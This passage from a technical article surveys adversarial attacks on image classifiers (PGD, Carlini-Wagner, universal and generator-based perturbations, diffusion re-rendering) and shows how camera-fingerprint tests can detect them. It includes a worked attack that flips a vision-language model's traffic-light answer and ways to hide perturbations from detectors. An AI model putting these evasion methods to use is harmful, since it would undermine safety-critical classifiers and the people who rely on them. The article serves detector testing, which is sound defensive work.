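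Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at very similar losses, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. One photograph therefore has a great many adversarial versions whose noise patterns have almost nothing in common, so a detector can't work by recognising a familiar pattern.

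The narrow spread of losses also led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This conjecture is the main argument for treating PGD as the standard test, though it is based on experiments and has no proof from them. It concerns the damage an attack can do within a fixed noise budget. An attacker who does just enough damage with as little noise as possible is a bigger problem for a detector.

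### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label *t*, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The first term is the squared L2 length of the change. The second is a penalty for not yet having reached the target:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If the logits are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "ostrich", and the target is "dog", the penalty is 4 − 3 = 1. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once "dog" matches the highest other logit, and further steps only shrink the noise. With κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5. The number *c* sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest *c* that works, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep every pixel valid, they write the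 perturbed image as ½(tanh *w* + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise *w*. An adaptive attacker can add further penalties to the formula, such as the detector's score.

On ImageNet, every attack on the Inception v3 network succeeded. The average L2 length of the change was 0.32 for the easiest wrong label, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the network's least likely label. These changes are small. An Inception image has 268,203 values, and in an ordinary 8-bit file a changed value differs by at least one level, so a change of length 0.32 can alter at most about 6,700 values, or 2.5% of them.

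Spread evenly, that comes to 0.16 levels per value, far below the 1.8 levels of daylight camera noise and well below the sensor fingerprint's 0.7. In the demosaicing example, the correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.49. Averaging over 100,000 pixels makes a shift of 0.01 measurable, but only by comparison with the correlation that photograph would have had without the attack, and processing differences between phones surely change the correlation by much more than 0.01. A random target would lower the correlation to about 0.43 and the least likely label would lower it to about 0.27, so a tester who uses only difficult targets will make the detector look better than it is.

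The paper also has versions for the other two norms, L∞ and L0. The L∞ version reached the easiest wrong label with a maximum change of 0.004, about one level. The L0 version limits how many pixels are altered, but not how much each one changes. It altered 48 of 89,401 pixels to reach the easiest label and 410 to reach a random target. This noise is sparse and strong, more like scattered hot pixels than grain. It would barely affect an average over the whole picture, but a test that compares each pixel with its neighbours might detect it easily.

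Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded every time, so the classifier was nearly as vulnerable as before. The earlier attacks had failed because distillation made the logits so large that the softmax probabilities came out as almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradients those attacks relied on rounded to zero. A failed attack is therefore not good evidence that a defence works until the gradients have been checked.

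### One pattern for many images

The attacks so far compute fresh noise for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern η that changes the label of most images it is added to. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, states the goal as

$$\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) \neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where *f*(*x*) is the label and δ is now the share of images that may escape. The original method runs through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern fails on one, it finds the smallest extra push that works, using an attack called DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear around the current point and steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. It adds that push to the pattern, projects the result back into the budget and moves on to the next image.

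*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) tested such patterns on 50,000 ImageNet images and reported that a pattern could change the label more than 90% of the time. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives the usual rate as about 80% for noise with around 4% of the image's norm, and about 50% when the attacker has only 2,000 training images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used a different algorithm and exceeded 60% with only 64 images.

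Reusing a pattern is convenient for the attacker but gives the defender a chance to detect it. Combining noise residuals from a batch of uploads, as analysts do to estimate a sensor fingerprint, should also reveal a universal perturbation. Unlike a fingerprint, the perturbation would appear in pictures from unrelated cameras and wouldn't grow stronger with brightness. An attacker can make detection harder by rotating between several patterns, since the algorithm can produce many. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, built patterns that are sparse rather than dense and still attack the original model effectively.

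### Attacks without access to the model

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradients, but can train a substitute model on the labels the target gives to submitted images, attack the substitute with any of the methods above, and rely on the perturbations transferring to the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) notes that collecting the labels can take many queries, which makes the attacker easier to notice. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred perturbations and 46% against white-box PGD. A higher κ makes transfer more likely because the perturbation fools the substitute by a wider margin.

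Transfer attacks are also a useful check on the white-box test. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had an error rate of 17.9% under direct FGSM but 19.6% on perturbations computed for an ordinary network. An attacker with full access to the network should never do worse than one without it, so a result like this suggests that the direct attack was too weak.

The alternative is to estimate the gradient from the target's scores. The attacker picks a random direction *u*, submits the image moved a small distance *h* each way, and computes

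$$g \approx \frac{L(x+hu) - L(x-hu)}{2h}\,u$$

A single estimate of this kind is very rough when the image has 150,528 values, so the attacker averages many estimates and then takes a step as in PGD. The resulting noise is again dense.

Square Attack uses no gradients. *DeepProv* (2025) describes it as starting with vertical stripes, then trying square patches of noise at random and keeping those that help. Unlike noise with random signs, each patch shifts every pixel inside it by the same amount, so the local grain and its correlations survive, and the change shows only at the edges of the stripes and squares. A detector tuned on FGSM and PGD could well miss it. AutoAttack, a toolkit described in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025), runs several white-box and black-box attacks together, which makes it a convenient way to cover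 this range. Some attackers train a network to generate the noise instead of searching for it image by image.

### Recent attacks and targets

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) presents RisingAttacK, which dictates the classifier's whole ranking of labels. For a photograph of a cat, the attacker might want "car" ranked first, "tree" second and "table" third. At each step, the method linearises the network and collects the gradients that affect the ranking into a matrix. It then splits the matrix into the few image patterns that affect the ranking most, and solves for the smallest combination of them that produces the attacker's order. With a single target label, there are only six such patterns at each step.

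With one target and 60 steps, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of images on ResNet-50. The largest change was about 1.6 levels and the average about 0.3, so the noise is among the faintest, like Carlini and Wagner's. Forcing the top 20 labels succeeded 83% of the time, with a largest change of about 7 levels.

The claim that RisingAttacK beats the previous best method, QuadAttacK, in every setting deserves some caution, because it depends on a score the researchers devised, which multiplies relative success by relative quietness. When they forced the top five labels on ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeded on 57% of images and QuadAttacK on 99.8%, yet RisingAttacK still got the better score. Its noise was quieter on the images where it worked, but those may have been the easier ones.

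*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also found that adversarial noise has a simple structure. It broke perturbations into patterns ranked by strength and found that a few dominant patterns produced most of the effect. Independent random noise isn't concentrated in a few patterns, so a detector might use this difference, although processed camera noise isn't independent either.

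Gradient attacks also work on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates PGD on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. The image showed a red traffic light, and the question was whether to stop or go. The model scores every possible next word much as a classifier scores classes, so the attack's loss was the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". After 4 steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. "Go" led by 13.3 to 9.1 after 8 steps and by 13.7 to 5.6 after 20. The same procedure could make the model answer "eject", which a traffic system's designers probably wouldn't have planned for. Little changes for a camera-consistency test, because it examines the image rather than the model, and the update rule that makes the noise is the same.

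Detection is still useful because classifiers are not yet robust enough to do without it. The four models in Rossolini's 2026 tests had almost no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training helps, and Mądry and colleagues' 46% on CIFAR-10 was a landmark in 2017, but researchers are still looking for better methods. Recent attempts include *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026). A detector's results also depend on the classifier being attacked, because an attacker generally needs more noise to fool a more resistant classifier, which gives the detector more to find.

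### Saving the perturbed image

Attack software computes changes in fractions of a level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. Rounding hardly affects FGSM at 8 levels, but it can determine whether a quiet attack works. In the linear example, an aligned change of only 0.17 levels at every value moves the score by 1. Rounding turns each 0.17 into 0, which removes the attack. To get the same effect in an image file, the attacker has to change about 25,500 of the 150,528 values by one full level and leave the rest unchanged.

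*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that rounding can make the classifier's answer correct again, and that some papers don't mention whether they rounded. Carlini and Wagner's remedy is to round first and then, if the attack has weakened, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) discusses rounding at the end of every step so that later steps can compensate.

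*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) is the most relevant to a detector. An attacker has to round pixel values to whole numbers anyway, and can do so in a way that makes the attack harder to detect. The paper's method chooses among the nearby whole numbers using measures from steganography (hiding messages in pictures) that estimate how easily an analyst would notice a change at each pixel.

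The tester should save perturbed images in a lossless format such as PNG, reload them, and confirm that the classifier still gets them wrong. The clean photographs need exactly the same cropping, resizing and saving. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell a PNG from a JPEG and appear to detect attacks perfectly. Resizing also damages camera traces. If the real system shrinks full-size photographs for the classifier, the tester should perturb the full-size image, since that is what the detector will receive, and include the shrinking in the gradient calculation.

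### Settings to record

Small differences in attack settings can greatly change the detection rate, so each result needs a record of how the tester made the attack.

| Setting | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget | L∞, 8 levels out of 255 | Separates dense noise from sparse, and loud from quiet |
| Steps and step size | 20 steps of 2 levels | Ten steps of 1 level can't carry a value from −8 to +8 |
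| Restarts | 5 random starts | A single run may fail where another succeeds |
| Target | Any wrong label, a random one or the least likely | Harder targets need more noise and are easier to detect |
| Confidence (κ) | 0, then several higher values | A wider margin transfers better but adds noise |
| Model and access | ResNet-50, white-box | Transferred and query-based noise can look different |
| Saving | Rounded, PNG, label checked after reloading | Rounding can undo a quiet attack |

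The tester should compute the detection rate only on images that still fool the classifier after reloading, and report it separately for each attack because an average can hide large differences. A detector that catches every FGSM image but no Carlini-Wagner images would average 50% on an equal mix.

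## Making test attacks with generative networks

Most gradient attacks run a new search for every image. An attacker can instead train a neural network once, then use it to generate the noise, or a whole picture, in a single pass. This lets testers build large test sets quickly. It also makes the images a detector must handle less predictable, because some of these networks learn what real photographs look like, and others generate images without starting from a photograph.

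### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Many of these attacks build on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, from the paper *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks during training and has nothing to do with fooling an image classifier. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Each round of training has three steps:

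1. Collect a batch of real images and a batch from the generator.
2. Adjust the discriminator to give the real images higher probabilities and the generated ones lower.
3. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher probabilities.

An attacker can adapt an ordinary GAN, which only generates pictures, to make adversarial examples by adding the target classifier to the training loop and rewarding the generator when the classifier mislabels its output. FGSM also makes adversarial examples, but without a second network.

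### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, called their version AdvGAN. Its generator *G* takes an existing image *x* instead of random numbers and returns a perturbation *G*(*x*). The sum *x* + *G*(*x*) goes to both the classifier and the discriminator *D*. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

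The first part measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen label, using Carlini and Wagner's penalty with κ = 0. The second is the contest with the discriminator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the training images. The discriminator tries to raise this number and the generator tries to lower it. The third part limits the size of the perturbation:

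$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

It is zero while the perturbation's L2 length is below *c*, and grows with the excess once the length passes *c*. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

Once training ends, the attacker no longer needs the classifier, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call semi-whitebox. AdvGAN made 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack. FGSM is probably slower than AdvGAN because it has to run the classifier forwards and then backwards to get a gradient.

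AdvGAN has high success rates against undefended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, it fooled a Wide ResNet 99.3% of the time. On 100 ImageNet-style pictures, each with a random wrong label as its target, it fooled Inception v3 every time with changes of at most 0.01, or about 2.5 levels. Its MNIST results are less relevant to photographs because the budget was 0.3, or about 77 levels.

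Xiao and colleagues also trained a substitute for a classifier they could only query. When they trained the substitute once, on ordinary images, their attacks succeeded 10.3% and 13.3% of the time against two CIFAR-10 classifiers. When they kept retraining it on the target's outputs for the generator's latest images, the rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8%. A substitute trained only on ordinary images may well respond to adversarial images differently from the target.

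Adversarially trained classifiers were much harder to fool. AdvGAN attacks made without knowledge of the defence succeeded 6% to 19% of the time on MNIST and 14% to 29% of the time on CIFAR-10. They still succeeded more often than FGSM or the optimisation attack in all but one comparison.

### What the discriminator rewards

AdvGAN's discriminator can train the generator to make perturbations that pass a camera-consistency test. Suppose the discriminator has learned that neighbouring green values in a photograph are correlated, and a perturbation destroys that correlation. The discriminator might then give the image a probability of 0.1 of being real, which makes the generator's term in the loss ln(0.9) = −0.11. A perturbation that fooled the classifier equally well but kept the correlation might get 0.5, which lowers the term to ln(0.5) = −0.69. The generator is trained to minimise this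 term, so training favours the second perturbation. If the discriminator has never learned the correlation, both perturbations get the same score, and training does not push the generator to preserve it.

According to *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a generator with unlimited capacity does best when it matches the distribution of the real data exactly. No statistical test could then tell its images from real ones. AdvGAN has no such guarantee, because its networks are finite and its generator also has to fool a classifier, which may pull it away from realistic noise.

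The published experiments are a weak test of how well a generator can imitate camera traces. MNIST digits have no colour, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-style pictures are small, resized images that have probably lost most of their demosaicing pattern, so the discriminator had few camera traces to learn. A tester who wants a harder attack should train the discriminator on full-resolution photographs from the kinds of camera the detector has to accept.

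Xiao and colleagues tested realism by showing 50 workers pairs of original and perturbed pictures for two seconds each. The workers chose the perturbed picture as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 judgements, about what guessing would give. But few people would notice changes of 2.5 levels in two seconds, whatever their pattern, so the result is of little use for designing a detector.

The discriminator also seems to have helped the attack. On MNIST, the success rate was 98.3% with it and 91.1% without it. One would normally expect a further requirement on the generator to lower the success rate, so the gain is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it.

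### Generators without a discriminator

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, found that adding a discriminator's loss made their universal attack less effective. They therefore trained their generators only to fool the classifier, so the method isn't strictly a GAN, despite its name.

In the universal form of the attack, a network turns one fixed pattern of random pixel values into a single perturbation. The software scales the perturbation to the budget, adds it to each training image and adjusts the network according to the classifier's errors. In the image-dependent form, the network produces a separate perturbation for each image it receives. The table gives the share of 50,000 ImageNet photographs whose label changed, with a budget of 10 levels.

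| Classifier | Universal | Image-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

Giving the generator the image helped a great deal on Inception v3 but hardly at all on the two VGG networks. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that the image-dependent generator settled on simple patterns that work on most images. The universal form did better than the older iterative algorithm on both VGG networks, by 2 to 5 points. When the limit was on L2 length instead, it again did better on both but did worse on ResNet-152, with 79.5% against the older algorithm's 88.5%.

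Forcing a particular label is harder. Averaged over ten target labels, the universal form succeeded on 52.0% of images and the image-dependent form on 89.1%.

The image-dependent generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time, so it could perturb a million photographs in under five minutes. The Carlini-Wagner attack can take up to 200,000 gradient steps for one image. But the attacker must train the generator first, and Poursaeed and colleagues trained a new one for each target label.

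Some of the patterns look more like objects than grain. One universal perturbation included the shape of a bird, and the targeted ones resembled their target class. A test based on noise residuals may miss a shape many pixels wide, because a denoiser is likely to treat it as part of the scene and leave it in the denoised image, so it won't appear in the residual.

According to *NAT* (2025), later generators still often produce the same pattern whatever the image. Ten thousand pictures from one generator may therefore be little more than one test repeated ten thousand times, and a detector trained on them could score well by memorising the pattern. *NAT* trains a range of generators, each aimed at a single neuron in a middle layer of the classifier, and reports that using several of them with a small number of queries improved transfer by more than 20%. A tester can likewise train several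 generators and keep the pictures from some of them out of the detector's training set.

### Generators trained on paintings and comics

An attacker can train a generator to fool a photograph classifier without training it on photographs. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on about 80,000 paintings or 50,000 comics, then used them to alter ImageNet photographs. When each pixel could change by at most 10 levels, a generator trained on paintings to fool VGG-16 changed that network's label for 99.6% of the photographs.

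Their "discriminator" is an ordinary pretrained classifier with fixed parameters, and it does not judge whether images are real. Their main change was to the loss, which uses the difference between the logits of the perturbed and clean images. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "ostrich" are 4, 3 and 2 for a clean picture of a cat, and 3, 3.5 and 2 after the perturbation. The ordinary loss uses only the second set and comes to 1.10. The new loss uses the differences, −1, 0.5 and 0, and comes to 2.10, so it rewards the generator more for moving the classifier away from its original answer. With paintings as training images and ResNet-152 as the classifier, the new loss raised the rate of successful transfer to VGG-16 from 79.2% to 87.0%.

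The widely quoted figure of about 99% applies when the attacker trains against an ImageNet classifier. The effect was much smaller in the harder test, where the attacker had only a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. With a budget of 10 levels, generators trained on paintings and comics fooled three ImageNet classifiers on 29% to 48% of photographs, while Gaussian noise fooled them on 17% to 24%.

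The training images mattered less than the classifier. Generators trained against VGG-16 transferred to ResNet-152 on 47.9% of photographs when the training images were paintings, 58.2% with comics and 52.6% with ImageNet photographs.

These generators should be easier for a camera-consistency test to catch than a well-trained AdvGAN. A generator can learn little about demosaicing from paintings and comics, and the loss doesn't reward realistic noise. Smoothing the generator's output could still mislead a simple test, though. Naseer and colleagues found that a filter 3 pixels wide raised success against one adversarially trained network from 69.3% to 85.2%, at a budget of 16. Such a filter gives neighbouring pixels a correlation of about 0.7 when applied to independent random values. The generator's output isn't independent noise, and the software still has to cut it back to the budget, so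 the actual figure will differ. But smooth noise might raise the correlation between adjacent green values, whereas the FGSM-like noise in the demosaicing example lowered it, so a test should flag correlations that are either unusually high or unusually low.

### Images made from scratch

All the attacks above add a layer of noise to an existing picture. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) did not start from an existing picture. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from a person. The definition sets no limit on the size of a perturbation, and even Hendrycks's unaltered photographs of squirrels and dragonflies satisfy it.

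Their attack starts with a GAN whose generator *g* takes a list of random numbers *z*, called the latent code, and a class label. It then searches for a code whose image fools the classifier:

1. Choose the true class, such as the digit 3, and a random starting code.
2. Generate the image and compute a loss with three terms. One falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the attacker's label, one penalises codes that stray far from the start, and one falls as a separate classifier becomes more confident that the image is a 3.
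3. Adjust the code to reduce the loss, and repeat.
4. Ask five people to label the result, and count it as a success only if most of them see a 3.

Song and colleagues explain the attack with the linear argument used for pixel noise, but apply it to the numbers in the latent code.

The attack succeeded in 84% to 91% of attempts against adversarially trained classifiers on three datasets of digits and faces. It also fooled a classifier with a certified defence, which has a mathematical proof that small changes can't alter its answer. The proof limited perturbations of up to 0.1 to a success rate of 5.8%, but 88.8% of the generated digits fooled the classifier. The proof is still valid because it covers only small changes to given images. Tramèr's argument about detectors doesn't apply to these attacks either, for the same reason.

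Workers asked to pick the synthetic digit from a pair were right 76.8% of the time, compared with 92.9% for PGD with enough noise to match the attack's success rate. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) also found that adversarial training is a simple defence against Song and colleagues' attack, because their GAN stays fixed and a classifier can learn to label its images correctly. The paper instead trains the GAN against the classifier, which makes the attack work again and produces each image in one pass.

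The generator produces every pixel of such a picture, so there is no small added noise layer for a detector to find. The detector must instead recognize that the whole image was generated. If all legitimate inputs come from cameras, the absence of camera traces may make this attack easier to reject than a faint perturbation of a real photograph.

### Re-rendering with diffusion models

Most recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models, the technology behind many current image generators. Developers add noise to training images in many small steps and train a network to reverse the process. The network can then turn pure noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Many versions work on a compressed description of the picture, called a latent, and a decoder converts the final latent into pixels.

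Attackers can intervene in several ways. *ScoreAdv* (2025) starts with ordinary diffusion and, after each denoising step, nudges the image along the classifier's gradient towards the chosen label. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, describe three methods that begin with an existing photograph. DiffAttack changes the photograph's latent until the decoded image fools the classifier, and uses the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate, to hold the layout in place. ACA also searches among latents, with an approximate gradient because an exact one would have to pass through the whole denoising process. AdvPP draws images from a product of two probability distributions:

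$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

The first favours images that the classifier gives the target label, and the second favours images with the same meaning as the original. An image must score highly on both to be likely.

When the model works on latents, the decoder redraws every pixel, so the difference between the result and the original photograph includes the decoder's ordinary errors as well as the attack. The sensor's noise probably doesn't survive in any usable form. Alongside random noise, a tester therefore needs a second control made up of photographs put through the same encoder and decoder with no attack. A detector that rejects these as often as attacked ones would presumably also reject legitimate photographs edited with similar software.

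Another kind of unrestricted attack changes an image's colours. SemanticAdv, which Fazlija and colleagues also tested, shifts hue and saturation but leaves the brightness component alone, so much of the grain should survive. A test that examines only brightness could therefore miss the attack, while one that checks how noise is shared between the colour channels has a better chance of detecting it.

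People can still notice these changes. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 participants to rate images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack passed if its images scored, on average, within 0.2 of unaltered photographs. None of the six attacks passed, including the three that used diffusion. OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six and cost less than five dollars to run on 2,966 images, so an automatic visual check might be a useful addition to a noise test.

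The attacks also failed more often than they succeeded. The researchers targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and used only pictures that it classified correctly with high confidence. Six attempts on each of 2,966 pictures produced 6,924 adversarial examples, a success rate of about 39%. In later work, *VENOM* (2025) uses text-driven generation, and *IDATA* (2026) uses diffusion methods designed to produce attacks that transfer between models.

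### Comparison with gradient attacks

In 2019, generators looked like the stronger choice for attacks meant to transfer to other classifiers. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on paintings, using Inception v3 as the training classifier and limiting the change to each pixel to 16 levels. It fooled the related Inception v4 on 99.7% of images, while the best gradient attack in their comparison fooled it on 75.2%.

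Gradient attacks have improved a great deal since. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, also with a budget of 16 levels. The table gives success rates for five gradient methods, with the noise computed on ResNet-50. I-FGSM is PGD without the random start, and MI-FGSM adds momentum. MEF searches for noise that still works after small changes, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. The average covers eight ordinary classifiers, including ResNet-50, and five defences.

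| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 30.3% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

The 2019 generators beat attacks from the weaker end of this range, so they may no longer lead. Among generators, Wang and colleagues still rate Naseer's method as one of the two strongest against conventional convolutional networks. Two others, including one derived from AdvGAN, did less well against vision transformers.

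DiffAttack transferred less well, especially to convolutional networks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its emphasis on staying hard to see. It still belongs in a test set for a camera-based detector because it redraws the photograph, whereas OPS and MEF keep the original, including its camera traces, under at most 16 levels of added noise.

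## Testing an image when the camera is known

Most of the attacks in the last two sections add noise to the picture without removing the camera's traces. Someone who has the camera can measure its fingerprint in advance and check how strongly it appears in each new image. The operator of the production-line camera can do this, and so can a phone that checks its own pictures.

### Estimating the fingerprint

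The procedure comes from forensic camera identification:

1. Photograph a bright, even, out-of-focus surface, such as a white wall, a few dozen times.
2. Subtract a denoised copy of each photograph to get its noise residual *W*.
3. Combine the residuals into an estimate of the fingerprint *K*.
4. Compute the residual of each new image and correlate it with the estimate.
5. Reject the image if the match is too weak.

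Ordinary photographs also work, but the tester needs more of them because some of the scene remains in every residual. *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 100 to 200 photographs as typical.

The standard estimator, as Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, write it, is

$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_i W_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

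where *I*ᵢ is the *i*-th photograph and the calculation is separate for every pixel. Suppose a pixel has a true *K* of 0.005. In three photographs its brightness is 200, 100 and 50, and its residuals are 1.4, −0.3 and 1.0 levels. The estimate is

$$\hat K = \frac{200 \times 1.4 - 100 \times 0.3 + 50 \times 1.0}{200^2 + 100^2 + 50^2} = \frac{300}{52{,}500} \approx 0.0057$$

Dividing each residual by its brightness and averaging the three results would give 0.008. That method gives the dark photograph as much weight as the bright one, even though the dark one has the weakest fingerprint.

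Analysts then clean the estimate. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* describes subtracting averages and filtering the spectrum to suppress patterns left by demosaicing and JPEG blocks, which are not unique to one sensor. This makes sense for identifying a camera, but the demosaicing pattern was the best clue to an attack in the earlier example of a dim photograph, so the tester should measure it separately before filtering it out.

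### Scoring a new image

The simplest score is the normalised correlation between the new image's residual and the fingerprint expected in that image:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle W, \hat K I\rangle}{\|W\|\,\|\hat K I\|}$$

The numerator sums the pixel-by-pixel products of the two patterns, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their overall strength. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated patterns score close to 0.

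Forensic examiners more often use the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE. They compute ρ for every possible shift of one pattern against the other, which also allows for cropping, and compare the highest value with the rest:

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{\rho_{\text{peak}}^2}{\text{average of } \rho^2 \text{ over shifts away from the peak}}$$

For unrelated patterns of *n* pixels, the average of ρ² is about 1/*n*, so the PCE of a genuine match is roughly *n*ρ². The usual threshold is 60. Butora and Bas trace this threshold to a 2009 benchmark on a million JPEG images, in which about 1 in 40,000 comparisons with the wrong camera exceeded it.

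The camera from the earlier noise example shows what an attack does to these scores. At mid-grey, it has 0.7 levels of fingerprint and 1.8 levels of other noise in good light. Assume that the tester has estimated *K* from 50 such photographs, and that the denoiser is ideal, leaving all of the noise and none of the scene in the residual. The error in the estimate is then 1.8/√50, or about 0.25 levels, and a clean image scores

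$$\rho = \frac{0.7^2}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 1.8^2}\,\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.25^2}} \approx 0.34$$

The table shows the same calculation for a uniform grey image of 256 by 256 pixels under several of the attacks described earlier, assuming that the attack noise is unrelated to the camera's fingerprint.

| Image | Correlation | PCE |
|---|---|---|
| Good light, clean | 0.34 | 7,600 |
| Good light, quiet Carlini-Wagner noise (0.16 levels) | 0.34 | 7,550 |
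| Good light, PGD (4.7 levels) | 0.13 | 1,100 |
| Good light, FGSM (8 levels) | 0.08 | 420 |
| Poor light, clean | 0.09 | 510 |
| Poor light, FGSM (8 levels) | 0.06 | 240 |

Every attacked image scores far above the forensic threshold of 60, so a tester who uses that threshold would accept them all. The threshold is meant to establish whether a particular camera took the picture, and the camera did take each of these. To detect a perturbation, the tester has to compare the score with that camera's usual score in the same light. A threshold of 2,000 would catch both PGD and FGSM on a production line with steady lighting, but it would reject every clean picture taken in poor light.

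Carlini-Wagner noise is harder to detect. It changes the correlation by about 0.001, while chance alone moves it by about 0.004 in a picture of this size. Real pictures also vary more than grey ones. Verdoliva says the main difficulty is estimating the fingerprint from a single test image, because leftover scene content easily overwhelms it.

In the example, the attack lowers the correlation only by making the residual stronger. A tester who knows the camera and the lighting could detect that without the fingerprint, by measuring the residual's strength directly. The fingerprint adds evidence that the picture came from this particular sensor, so an attacker can't substitute a picture from another camera without also forging the fingerprint.

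### SPN Dash

SPN Dash, the mobile detector that Nixon and colleagues reported to be up to 94% accurate, applies this idea to adversarial noise. Nixon's dissertation, *Secure and Power-Efficient Computing on Mobile Platforms* (2019), presents the detection of adversarial noise in users' images as part of securing the data on a device.

The 94% is for images the same size as those in the table and may not hold for smaller ones. The PCE grows with the number of pixels, so every score in the table would fall to a quarter of its current value at 128 by 128 pixels. The reported tolerance to image scaling is plausible if the detector scales the fingerprint in the same way, although shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and weakens the fingerprint.

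The single figure also combines results for whatever attacks Nixon and colleagues used. In the worked example, the same detector would catch practically all FGSM images in steady good light but practically none with the quietest Carlini-Wagner noise. Nixon and colleagues make no claim in their summary about attackers who know how the detector works, so the figure is best treated as a result against attackers who are unaware of it.

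*FCDM* describes a later detector that builds a distribution of confidence levels for each of the most popular attacks and can suggest which attack an image contains. A version on a reconfigurable chip took 44.1 milliseconds per image and drew about 0.76 watts, so speed and power are unlikely to limit its use. *FCDM* also claims that the method works against unknown attacks. That claim is harder to accept, at least until someone tests the method on much weaker noise, because it relies on distributions learned from known attacks.

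### Matching only what compression removes

A forger can estimate a camera's fingerprint from photographs that its owner has posted online. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck, 2019) analyses a defence that uses the part of the fingerprint missing from those photographs.

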